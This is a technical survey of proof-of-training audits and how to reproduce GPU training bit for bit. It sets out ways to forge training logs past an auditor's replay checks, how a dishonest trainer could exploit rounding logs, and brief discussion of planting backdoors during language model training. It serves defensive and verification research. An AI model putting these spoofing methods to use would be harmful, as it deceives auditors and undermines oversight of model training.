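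The result of checking part of the log applies to the whole log only if the checked steps form what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, meaning that whenever any update in the log is false, at least one update in the subset is false too. Picking the largest updates does not guarantee this, because it ignores how updates depend on one another. Fang and colleagues found no method that guarantees it with less computation than replaying the whole log.

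The remaining gap is the precedence problem. In an ownership dispute, a valid log is supposed to show who trained the model first. This works only if knowing the final weights provides no shortcut to a valid log, as Jia and colleagues had already required. The requirement covers even logs in which every step is genuine, so neither a perfect tolerance nor a complete replay would solve the problem. Whether such a shortcut exists for deep networks is an open question. Fang and colleagues prove only that a method that reliably makes logs with much less computation than usual would have to keep producing logs from a set that honest training rarely reaches. In principle an auditor could look for that pattern, but nobody has turned the idea into a test.

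Their experiments suggest that a shortcut would be hard to find. The distance between separately trained ResNet-20 networks is larger than the length of the weight vector itself (55), so a thief is very unlikely to arrive at the stolen weights by chance. They then tried to steer a new network towards those weights using genuine training steps:

- They tried every example in the training set, one at a time, to see whether a step on it would bring the network closer to the stolen weights. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs. The update from a batch is the average of the updates from its examples, so reordering the data is unlikely to help.
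- They created artificial data to pull the network in the right direction. Reducing the distance to the stolen weights tended to increase the training loss, and the reverse.
- They let the thief tamper with the optimizer, which the original threat model does not allow. The distance fell steadily, but after as much computation as honest training it was still far from zero.

Fang and colleagues believe that there is currently no working method for faking a proof without including false steps, though they acknowledge that experiments cannot rule one out. All the successful spoofs therefore contain false steps that the auditor misses.

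The precedence problem matters most when the cheater has stolen the model. A developer that wants to hide something about its own run has the complete genuine log and needs to change only parts of it. Its success depends mainly on how large a change the tolerance allows and whether it can predict which steps the auditor will check.

### Repairing the tolerance

Saving checkpoints more often lets the auditor use a smaller δ but takes more storage. This stops Attack II, which failed on CIFAR-100 at k = 10. But it does not stop the infinitesimal attack, since more checkpoints also mean smaller gaps between them.

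A better repair is to make the tolerance depend on the size of the update. Fang and colleagues propose that the auditor reject a step unless

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the logged update, g′ is the replayed one, the bars denote length and α is a constant. With an empty step, g′ is almost zero, so the permitted difference is almost zero too and the auditor rejects the step. With α = 1, this rule rejected both the infinitesimal attack and Attack II. It also accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual, in all five runs, so slow training alone does not trigger a false alarm.

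At α = 1 the rule is still loose. If the replay moves a single weight by 0.8, the auditor accepts any logged move between 0.4 and 1.6. With many weights, the logged update can point almost 60 degrees away from the replayed one and still pass. The rule therefore rejects an empty step but leaves room to distort a genuine one. A smaller α would reduce that room, but to set it the auditor would again have to know how much honest replays vary.

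Zhang and colleagues suggest shrinking the tolerance as training proceeds, because errors in reproducing an honest run are larger early on. They add that a thief could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

*PoTS* (2025), a scheme for detecting backdoors during language model training, sets the threshold by measurement because there is no theory to derive it from. The auditor trains with different random choices, measures how far apart the results are, and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of those distances. A threshold at the 99th percentile, for example, would wrongly reject about one honest step in a hundred. This works only if the auditor's runs vary in the same way as the trainer's.

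*OVIG* (2026) compares several checks by the largest manipulation of training each would miss, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. A check based on how well the model had memorized its recent data allowed manipulations with a strength of about 1, and 86% of the attacks achieved their aim. Replaying every step with a straight-line tolerance cut the permitted strength to about 0.0001, and none of the attacks succeeded. *OVIG*'s own method allowed only about a hundredth of that strength. The comparison treats each method as a mathematical limit on the attack and does not test complete systems. It also covers only a trainer who distorts genuine training, so it does not show whether these checks would catch a thief who skips training.

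### Unpredictable selection and early commitments

Choosing which updates to replay at random fixes the weakness that the blindfold attack exploits. Only 5 of the 390 updates in an epoch are genuine in that attack, so a single random replay has about a 99% chance of picking a false one. Random selection is likely to miss a single long jump between two genuine logs, so an auditor can also replay the largest updates. Neither rule helps if the tolerance is too loose to reject a false step when the auditor replays it.

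If the auditor has a commitment to the dataset from before training began, images altered later will not match it. The original scheme requires only a hash of each batch, so a thief can alter the images before submitting the log and hash the altered versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the dataset's integrity would easily defeat their attacks. They argue that the auditor often cannot do this, for example when two hospitals that share data both claim a model and the auditor has seen neither dataset. To show that the two claimants do not need to use the same images, they split CIFAR-10 into halves and made the honest log from one half and a successful spoof from the other.

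Fang and colleagues point out that even a data commitment made when the thief submits the log makes such attacks more work, because the thief has to prepare data for every step instead of waiting to see which ones the auditor requests. But no data commitment affects the infinitesimal attack, which works just as well with the genuine dataset.

The timestamps in the original scheme partly address the precedence problem by showing which claim came first, as long as the real owner publishes before anyone can steal the model. This doesn't require any theory of optimization. Timestamps don't help when a developer fakes its own log, because there is no earlier claim to compare it with.

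### Checks that do not replay training

Some later schemes avoid these attacks by giving up replay. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks, which are patterns of bits that the trainer hides in a model's weights. It divides the run into segments called shards. For each shard, the trainer hashes the previous shard's final weights together with a secret number from the auditor, and the hash determines the shard's watermark and where it goes in the weights. The trainer adds a term to the loss that pushes the weights towards this pattern, and ends the shard when at least 99% of the bits are readable.

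To check a shard, the auditor uses the checkpoint at its start to work out which watermark the checkpoint at its end should contain, then looks for that watermark and tests the later checkpoint's accuracy. With 2,048-bit watermarks, the whole check took about 1% to 8% of the training time, compared with more than 90% for replaying every interval. The auditor never saw the training data.

This removes the tolerance on weights and the choice of steps to replay, so attacks on either no longer apply. Changing one checkpoint also invalidates the watermarks that follow it. But a watermark shows only that the trainer fitted the right bits into the weights, which it can do while training on any data. Deng and colleagues assume that the trainer does not tamper with the training itself, although it may exaggerate how much work it did.

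They deal with the precedence problem by assumption too. They consider only cheats who want to sell a model in a marketplace that requires a valid watermark, and they count an attack as a failure if it takes at least as many resources as honest training. In their tests, forging took 1.1 to 4 times as many resources as making an honest proof. The lower figure is only 10% more, and a developer with something to hide might well spend that much extra.

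In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to cover whole classes of attack. A thief can start with the training program and data and produce the checkpoints from them, or invent the checkpoints first and look for a program and data that fit them. In either case, the thief can manipulate the program or fabricate the data. In the infinitesimal attack, for example, the thief invents checkpoints and manipulates the program by setting a tiny learning rate.

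Chang and colleagues make two assumptions about computation. The first is that a training method can reach the stolen weights with less computation only by using those weights. The second is that finding data that produces a chosen update takes at least as much computation as running the step, unless the step gives the same result whatever the data. Fang and colleagues had left much of this open. Under these assumptions, Chang and colleagues show that if the thief manipulates the program, the checkpoints contain less information about the training data than those of an honest run. The auditor can therefore try to reconstruct data from each log by adjusting artificial images until training on them produces similar checkpoints. The auditor then trains new models on those images and measures their accuracy. The party whose log yields the most accurate models wins the dispute.

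Chang and colleagues compared honest logs with seven forged ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three networks for each dataset. With the largest set of artificial images, the honest log had higher accuracy than the forgeries in all six cases. Its accuracy was between 1.19 and 9 times that of the infinitesimal attack. The ratio fell as low as 1.07 for forgeries made by training with an extra loss term that pulled the model towards the stolen weights. With fewer artificial images, the method sometimes chose a forgery, and in the worst case the honest log's accuracy was 0.54 times the forgery's.

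This method addresses the tolerance weakness for ownership disputes and keeps the training data private. However, it picks the best of several competing logs, so an auditor with only one developer's log would need another standard. Chang and colleagues also say that language models are harder to handle, because most methods for reconstructing data are designed for images and the computation grows with model size.

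### What an exact match would rule out

All the tolerance attacks depend on the auditor accepting replayed weights that are close but not identical to the logged ones. If the auditor required a bit-for-bit match, some of the spoofs would become impossible and others would be unaffected.

| Spoof | Result if the match must be exact |
|---|---|
| Interpolated checkpoints with a tiny learning rate | Fails at any false step that the auditor replays, because the weights do not reach the next checkpoint |
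| Interpolated checkpoints with altered data (Attacks II and III) | Fails for the same reason |
| One altered batch that leads to the stolen weights (Attack I) | Would have to reproduce every bit, when it could not even get close |
| Large genuine updates that divert the auditor | Still works for the steps that the auditor does not replay |
| Extra loss term that pulls towards the stolen weights | Passes, because the program really does produce these steps; someone has to inspect the program |
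| A cheaper path made entirely of genuine steps | Would pass, if anyone found one |

An exact match also doesn't rule out that other data could have produced the same update. But the auditor would not have to model the noise, and if the auditor also chose which parts of the log to check at random after the trainer had committed to it, none of the practical attacks that Zhang, Fang and their colleagues demonstrated would work reliably.

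A check that rejects fake logs must also accept honest ones. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that compares hashes of the replayed and logged weights. An honest trainer can fail that comparison because the auditor's hardware may round a number differently, which is also why Jia and colleagues decided against hashes.

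## Why does the same training step give different weights on different GPUs?

Two machines that run the same training step on the same inputs often produce different weights. The step consists of additions and multiplications, and computers round almost every result. The total rounding error depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between GPUs.

Computers store weights and gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. The common 32-bit format, FP32, holds about seven decimal digits, and the 16-bit format, FP16, holds about three. If an exact result has more digits than fit, the processor rounds it. Virtually all mainstream computers follow the IEEE 754 standard for this, according to NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*. But machines that round each result the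 same way can still add the numbers in a different order.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds a = 1.00, b = 0.004 and c = 0.004:

- For (a + b) + c, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding c gives 1.004 again, so the result is 1.00.
- For a + (b + c), the first sum is 0.008. Adding it to a gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. A small number can be lost entirely when added to a much larger one. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for speeding up repeatable training, gives an example in FP32: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ evaluates to 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ evaluates to 10⁻⁶.

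Training programs often add in one format and store the result in a shorter one. This second rounding can remove a difference or enlarge it. Srivastava and colleagues show this by adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32 and rounding the sum to FP16:

| Order of addition | FP32 sum | FP16 result |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628…) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628… | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

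The two FP32 sums are about 0.0000019 apart, the smallest possible gap between FP32 numbers of this size. The nearest FP16 numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125. The first sum is just above the midpoint, so it rounds up. The second is exactly on it, and the standard's rule for ties rounds it down. The rounded results are 0.0156 apart, about 8,000 times the original difference.

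Most sums are not this close to a halfway point. The order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 also affects the FP32 sum, but both results round to the same FP16 number. Computing with extra digits and then rounding therefore makes disagreements rarer but cannot eliminate them.

### Repeated runs on one machine

A GPU splits a long sum among many groups of threads, called thread blocks, which work at the same time. In the fastest method, each block adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Small delays, for instance in fetching data from memory, can change the order in which blocks finish, and therefore the order of the additions. As a result, the same GPU can give two different totals from the same inputs.

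In language models, this mainly affects attention, the operation that relates each token (a word or part of a word) to other tokens. During the backward pass, which computes gradients, many thread blocks contribute to the same gradients. Qiang and colleagues ran identical backward passes ten times and recorded the largest deviation in any gradient value. It averaged 0.00024 when every token could attend to all the others, and 0.00049 when each token could attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was zero.

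They report that making other operations repeatable adds little overhead. Matrix multiplication varies only if the GPU splits a single sum between blocks, which is rarely necessary with large training batches. Operations that process each number separately have no sum to reorder.

The software may also choose a different algorithm from run to run. NVIDIA's cuDNN library can time several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks, and keep the fastest. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), timing noise can change the choice even on the same machine.

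### Different kinds of hardware

Two different models of GPU can give different results even if each always gives the same result when it repeats a computation. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPUs have different numbers and sizes of compute units, so software divides a matrix multiplication into different pieces, or tiles, to keep each GPU busy. The choice of tiles affects the order of addition, as do cache sizes and memory delays.

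Icey, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum, reported in *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types* that a program gave different results on two machines from the same inputs. The program multiplied two lists of numbers pairwise and added up the products. The results differed by 0.0000152587890625 (2⁻¹⁶) or 0.000030517578125 (2⁻¹⁵), both exact powers of two, as one would expect if only the last binary digits differed.

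Donaghy and colleagues describe further differences that have nothing to do with the order of addition:

- A processor can compute a × b + c as a single operation, called a fused multiply-add, and round once, or it can round the product before adding. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 with one rounding and 0 with two. Compilers make different choices for different hardware.
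- Ordinary processors divide directly when averaging gradients, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999.
- Apple GPUs replace subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, with zero. NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

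Even two NVIDIA GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues tested five types and got identical numbers as long as they requested no more than 40,960 at once. At 40,961, an older GPU gave different numbers from the rest, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti did too. These differences can cause much larger errors than rounding does, because if a training step switches off random parts of the network, the auditor's GPU may switch off different parts from the trainer's.

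### Different cluster layouts

Large training runs divide each batch among many GPUs. Each GPU computes the gradient for its share, and the cluster adds these gradients together. An auditor with one GPU can compute the gradients one at a time but must add them in the cluster's order to reproduce the weights.

Suppose four GPUs produce the gradients 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004, and each sum is again rounded to three significant digits. Adding them one at a time gives 1.00. Adding them in pairs gives 1.00 and 0.008, which add up to 1.01 after rounding. The order usually depends on the number of GPUs and the method the communication software selects. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the gradients on a single device matched NVIDIA's standard communication library to within about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit.

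The layout can also change which examples go into a step. With conventional data loaders, changing the number of GPUs that share the data changes the order of the batches. An auditor who has only the dataset and the random seed could therefore replay a step on the wrong examples. Logging the exact examples used in each step prevents this, but the auditor still needs to know how the cluster divided them and combined the gradients.

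### What a deterministic mode fixes

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic computation produces the same bits every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible computation also produces those bits on different kinds of hardware. The deterministic mode in a framework such as PyTorch provides only determinism.

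To make a PyTorch run repeatable, the developer fixes the random seeds, stops cuDNN from choosing algorithms by speed, and turns on a setting that replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones. If an operation has no deterministic version, the program stops with an error. Developers can choose a warning instead, but the faster attention methods then keep using their nondeterministic code. If a log records only that deterministic mode was on, the run may therefore still not be exactly repeatable.

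PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU. Its attention methods may also not match bit for bit. PyTorch's deterministic mode can keep a fast attention method and fix the order of addition, while the mode that NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes switches to a simpler attention method. Two deterministic setups can each reproduce their own results exactly but differ from each other, so the auditor needs the trainer's exact software and settings.

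In *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, NVIDIA describes a choice of three settings for adding up long lists of numbers:

| Setting | How the GPU adds | Where the result repeats | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| not_guaranteed | In whatever order the blocks finish | No guarantee | Fastest |
| run_to_run (the default) | In a fixed tree of partial sums | On the same GPU with the same settings | Slightly slower |
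| gpu_to_gpu | Groups numbers by size and adds them in a fixed structure | On different NVIDIA GPUs | 20% to 30% more time for large sums |

The gpu_to_gpu setting gives bitwise reproducibility across NVIDIA GPUs only for these sums, not for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training. NVIDIA warns that a function in one of its matrix libraries may give bitwise different results for the same inputs on a different GPU architecture or with a different number of threads.

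Determinism on a single GPU type also takes extra time. Qiang and colleagues measured up to 37.9% lower throughput for the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program. At that rate, the pass takes about 1.6 times as long, because blocks have to wait their turn to add. *FoldAttention* (2026), a paper on a different attention method, reports a maximum loss of 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. These figures cover only one part of a training step, so the whole step slows less.

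Much of the waiting comes from how the GPU schedules the work. Qiang and colleagues changed the schedule so that blocks work on different parts of the gradient at the same time, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times faster on NVIDIA H800 GPUs. A complete transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, ran about 5% faster on average than with the earlier deterministic version.

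### How a rounding difference grows

Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in one step affects the next. In the one-weight model from earlier, without momentum and with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the batch (2, 6) turns w into 0.6w + 1.2. If two machines start that step with weights 0.0000001 apart, the difference shrinks by 40%, and further steps soon make it negligible. With a learning rate of 0.6, the step turns w into −1.4w + 7.2, so the difference grows by 40% each time and reaches about 1 after 48 steps.

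In this small model, a learning rate that high also ruins training. But a deep network has many weights, and differences in some combinations of them can grow while the model still improves. Every step also adds new rounding differences.

Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect on three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare's text. They used the same software, random seed and deterministic settings throughout. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, unlike the whole-run replays of Jia and colleagues. But the weights from different types of GPU grew further apart as training went on.

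Srivastava and colleagues also compared the effect of changing the GPU type with that of changing the order of the training data. The figures are averages over ten pairs of models:

| What differed | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Data order | 133.2 | 5.3 |

Changing the GPU moved the weights less than 1% as far as reordering the data did, and the outputs about 5% as far, though the paper describes the models from different GPUs as "fundamentally different". A difference this small would matter little to most users, but it is enough to make an exact comparison fail.

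### A tolerance or an exact match

An auditor whose hardware differs from the trainer's can either accept small differences or find a way to reproduce the trainer's weights bit for bit. A tolerance that covers every permitted type of GPU leaves room for the spoofs described earlier. Donaghy and colleagues argue that probabilistic checks such as proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor, since a few training examples may be enough to plant one.

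Requiring an exact match removes that room, but then a single different bit makes an honest log fail. The most direct solution is for the auditor to use the same GPU type, software, settings and order of addition as the trainer. This limits auditing to people with access to that hardware, and they must keep it and the old software for as long as someone might want to check the log.

Researchers have to make different machines produce the same results so that other people can check the log. Donaghy and colleagues use the RepOps library to fix the order and rounding of each operation, while Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer keep a rounding log for the auditor to follow. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the GPU's matrix arithmetic on a CPU.

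## How can a training step be made to replay exactly on another machine?

A trainer and an auditor with different hardware can get identical weights in several ways. The trainer can log how its machine rounded so that the auditor's machine can round the same way. Both can run software that adds numbers in one fixed order, or the auditor can write a program that imitates the trainer's GPU. These methods differ in who does the extra work and in how much of a training step they cover so far.

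### Logging how the trainer's machine rounded

Srivastava and colleagues rely on the fact that two GPUs usually disagree only in the last few digits of a result. In their experiments, both parties compute each layer in FP64, a 64-bit format that holds about 16 decimal digits, then round its outputs to FP32, which holds about seven. They do this in both the forward and backward passes. Two results that agree to 14 digits will almost always round to the same seven-digit number, so the rounding removes nearly all the differences.

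The two machines may round a value in opposite directions when it is almost exactly halfway between two available numbers, as in the earlier FP16 example. To prevent this, the trainer keeps a rounding log that records "up", "down" or "ignore" for every output of every layer.

Suppose both machines compute with six digits and round to three. Near 1, the available numbers are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on, with gaps of 0.01.

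| Trainer's value | Trainer rounds to | Log entry | Auditor's value | Auditor alone would get | Auditor with the log gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00501 | 1.01 | up | 1.00499 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1.00400 | 1.00 | down | 1.00398 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.02001 | 1.02 | ignore | 1.01999 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

In the first row, the auditor's machine would round down, but the entry is "up", so the auditor takes the next number above. In the second row, the two machines get the same result, so the entry changes nothing.

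The third row shows why the trainer cannot log every direction. The trainer's value is slightly above 1.02 and rounds down to it, while the auditor's is slightly below and rounds up to it. If the log entry were "down", the auditor would move down to 1.01, introducing an error. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to. With a threshold of a quarter of the gap between adjacent numbers, here 0.0025, the method works as long as the two machines' unrounded values differ by less than the threshold.

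For FP64 and FP32, that condition leaves a lot of room for rounding error, because a quarter of a gap in FP32 contains about 134 million gaps in FP64. It can still fail when large numbers nearly cancel, because their rounding errors remain in the small result.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured how far they could raise the threshold for each kind of layer, because a higher threshold produces longer runs of "ignore", which compress well. The highest safe threshold was 0.305 of the gap between FP32 numbers for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer (a matrix multiplication) and 0.499 for layers that only rescale their inputs. If the values are spread evenly across that gap, the trainer would log a direction for about 39% of outputs from a convolution, 7% from a linear layer and 0.2% from a rescaling layer.

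### What a rounding log costs

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 runs described earlier, using every pairing of their three GPU types as trainer and auditor. The weights matched bit for bit in all cases. When they rounded but left out the auditor's corrections, the two runs diverged. They drew random numbers in blocks of at most 40,960 so that every GPU type would produce the same ones.

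An exact match lets the two parties compare 32-byte hashes instead of whole sets of weights, which Jia and colleagues had ruled out for proof-of-learning. The table gives the costs for a single training step:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without the method | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
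| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as training without rounding or writing to disk, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If that baseline already used FP64, the slowdown compared with ordinary FP32 training would be larger. Srivastava and colleagues list the slower arithmetic as a limitation.

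Most of the storage saving comes from packing five entries into each byte. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations, which fit within the 256 values a byte can represent.

For GPT-2, the auditor used only about 21 of the roughly 92 million log entries per step. But the trainer has to log all of them, because it can't predict which ones the auditor's results will make necessary. Rounding more coarsely makes borderline values rarer. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped another five binary digits, the auditor needed no corrections in their tests and accuracy did not change, though training took longer. A trainer would still need the log for a long run, since a single borderline value can break the match.

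The log's size becomes a serious problem in larger runs. With the coarsest rounding, the GPT-2 log came to 18 MB per step, but each step processed only eight sequences of 64 tokens, or 512 tokens in all. Every further token adds its own layer outputs, and each output needs an entry. For most of the Open-1B run, Donaghy and colleagues used 4,718,592 tokens per step, which is 9,216 times as many:

18 MB × 9,216 ≈ 166 GB per step

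This assumes a model no larger than GPT-2, and Open-1B has about 14 times as many weights. Over the 400 billion tokens of that run, the log would grow to about 14 petabytes.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's state at every step, as proof-of-learning can require, would take 2.78 GB per step, more than 140 times as much as their log. But the log grows with the batch and the checkpoint doesn't, so by their figures the log would be larger than the checkpoint above about 79,000 tokens per step.

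An auditor who spot-checks needs the log only for the chosen steps, but the trainer has to keep the entire log until the auditor has chosen. The trainer could instead rerun the chosen steps on its own hardware and write the log then. However, it would have to keep that hardware available, and it would commit to its rounding choices only after learning which steps the auditor would check.

### Could a trainer misuse the log?

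Because the auditor follows the trainer's rounding, a dishonest trainer has some control over the replay. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. If n values are close to a halfway point, the trainer can round each of them either way, so it can choose any of 2ⁿ models that would all pass. With 21 such values in one step, it has about two million models to choose from.

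Srivastava and colleagues argue that control over rounding is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every model a trainer could reach this way comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU type moves the weights far less than reordering the data does, so a client who would accept any data order has little reason to object to any of these models. However, those measurements compare honest runs, and they leave open how far a trainer could get by choosing each rounding with a goal in mind.

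This analysis assumes that the auditor copies the trainer's rounding choice only near a halfway point, but the published rule does not check for this. If the auditor computes 1.001 and the log entry is "up", the rule gives 1.01, even though an honest trainer's machine would round to 1.00. A trainer could therefore choose either of the two neighbouring numbers when rounding any value.

The auditor can limit this by following the log only when its own value is within a set margin of a halfway point. The margin would have to cover the largest difference that honest machines produce. The trainer would still control every value within that margin, not only the 20 or so per step on which the two machines disagree.

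### One fixed order on every machine

The RepOps library makes the log unnecessary by fixing the order of the additions, an idea that comes from RepDL, an earlier Microsoft library. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues built RepOps and a protocol for settling disputes over outsourced training at Gensyn, a company that offers machine learning on a network of other people's GPUs. *Verde* (2025) describes both.

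In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. These numbers do not depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them at the same time and in any order. RepOps still allows this, but it adds the products within each sum one at a time, from first to last. It also uses its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, so that their internal steps always run in the same order.

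RepOps gives the same result on every machine, but not necessarily the most accurate one. In the earlier example with three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004 one at a time gave 1.00, and adding them in pairs gave 1.01. With RepOps, every machine would get 1.00, even though 1.01 is closer to the exact sum of 1.012.

The order of addition is only one of the differences between machines. In the later version of RepOps that Donaghy and colleagues describe, the library also fixes the following:

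- It rounds twice when it computes a × b + c, even on hardware that could use a fused multiply-add.
- It replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine, as Apple GPUs do.
- It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The 500th number is therefore the same however many numbers the program requests and however the GPU divides the work.

Their general rule is to make every machine behave like the least capable one.

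### How much RepOps slows training

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch using NVIDIA's optimized cuDNN library. The table gives the extra time that RepOps took, for running a model (inference) and for training it:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
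| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The paper's introduction gives an overhead of around 60% for the one-billion-weight Llama, but this applies only to the A100. On the T4, a smaller and slower GPU, training took 4.7 times as long as with PyTorch.

Small models slow down more because a fixed order leaves the GPU less work to do in parallel. Multiplying 256-by-256 matrices took about three times as long as normal. For large matrices, the slowdown settled at about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090, although other parts of the paper give lower figures.

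Both sides of the comparison used FP32, but developers usually train language models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats on Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs specialized for matrix multiplication. According to Badash and colleagues, Tensor Cores do some calculations at least ten times as fast as the GPU's general-purpose cores. A developer who switched from Tensor Cores to the FP32 version of RepOps could therefore lose much more speed than the table shows.

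Arun and colleagues argue that RepOps is better than a rounding log because it stores nothing and doesn't depend on the errors staying within the extra digits. They attribute the 18 MB log to the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues measured it on the 117-million-weight version, so storage is a bigger problem than Arun and colleagues suggest. Arun and colleagues also cite RepOps' ability to work in lower-precision formats as an advantage, but their implementation supported only FP32 at the time, because fewer machines follow the standard for FP16.

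Donaghy and colleagues were able to use fast low-precision hardware again by doing most of the matrix multiplications with integers. They round the inputs to 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit total. Integer addition is exact, so 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1,012 in any order, and each GPU can use whichever order is fastest. The total has room for about 130,000 products, far more than any sum in their model needs. Rounding now happens only when the program converts numbers to integers and back, and RepOps does those steps the same way on every machine. The disadvantage is that the model has to learn from less precise values.

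The version of RepOps in *Verde* reproduced results only when each party used a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues extended its fixed order of addition to the sums that combine gradients across a cluster. With either version, the trainer has to use RepOps from the first step. An auditor cannot apply it later to a run that used ordinary software, because the recorded weights came from a different order of addition.

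### Imitating the trainer's GPU

In *Hawkeye*, Badash and colleagues wrote CPU programs that reproduce a Tensor Core's matrix multiplications bit for bit. The trainer doesn't have to change how it does these multiplications, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used.

A Tensor Core multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers at a time. For each number in the result, it adds 16 products to a running total. NVIDIA does not fully document the order of these additions or how many digits the hardware keeps in intermediate results. Badash and colleagues worked out these details by feeding in specially chosen numbers and looking at the results.

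To find the order in which the hardware adds numbers, Badash and colleagues made some of the inputs very large, so that they cancelled each other out, and the rest very small. Suppose a machine with three significant digits adds 1000, −1000 and 1. If it combines the two large numbers first, the result is 1. If it adds 1 to 1000 first, the 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0. They tried this with every possible group of inputs. They found that GPUs of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, such as the A100, first add the running total and the first eight products, then add the other eight products to the result. GPUs of the newer Hopper generation add the running total and all 16 products in a single stage.

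Another test measured how many digits the hardware keeps. It added 1, −1 and a small power of two, halving the small number until it no longer appeared in the result. The smallest number that still appeared on Ampere was 2⁻²⁴, and Hopper keeps one more binary digit.

One test of how the hardware treats digits it can't keep used a number three-quarters the size of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value would have given 2⁻²⁴, but the result was 0, so the hardware cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding. A simulator that rounded to the nearest value would get many sums wrong.

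In one test of unusual values, products of 2¹²⁸ and −2¹²⁸ cancelled correctly, although both are slightly too large for FP32. The hardware can therefore handle larger numbers during a sum than it can return at the end.

Badash and colleagues built these rules into simulators, whose results matched those of real GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random block multiplications. The simulators cover three generations of NVIDIA GPU (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and three number formats (FP16, BF16 and the 8-bit FP8). BF16 is a 16-bit format like FP16, but with a wider range and fewer digits of precision. The simulators don't cover NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation or any other manufacturer's hardware.

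### What emulation costs and still lacks

With *Hawkeye*, nearly all of the extra cost falls on the auditor. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds, depending on the format and the GPU that it imitated. One such multiplication involves about 69 billion products. Training needs roughly three products per weight for each token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At that speed, the matrix multiplications would take:

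- about two minutes for a GPT-2 step of 512 tokens;
- about four months for a step of 4.7 million tokens on a model the size of Open-1B, which has 1.08 billion weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers).

An auditor could split the larger job among many processors. Badash and colleagues expect a better-optimized GPU version to be faster, and they argue that a slow check is acceptable because the auditor needs to do it only once.

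The trainer still has to use deterministic software. If a GPU adds partial sums in whatever order its thread blocks finish, no simulator can recover that order afterwards.

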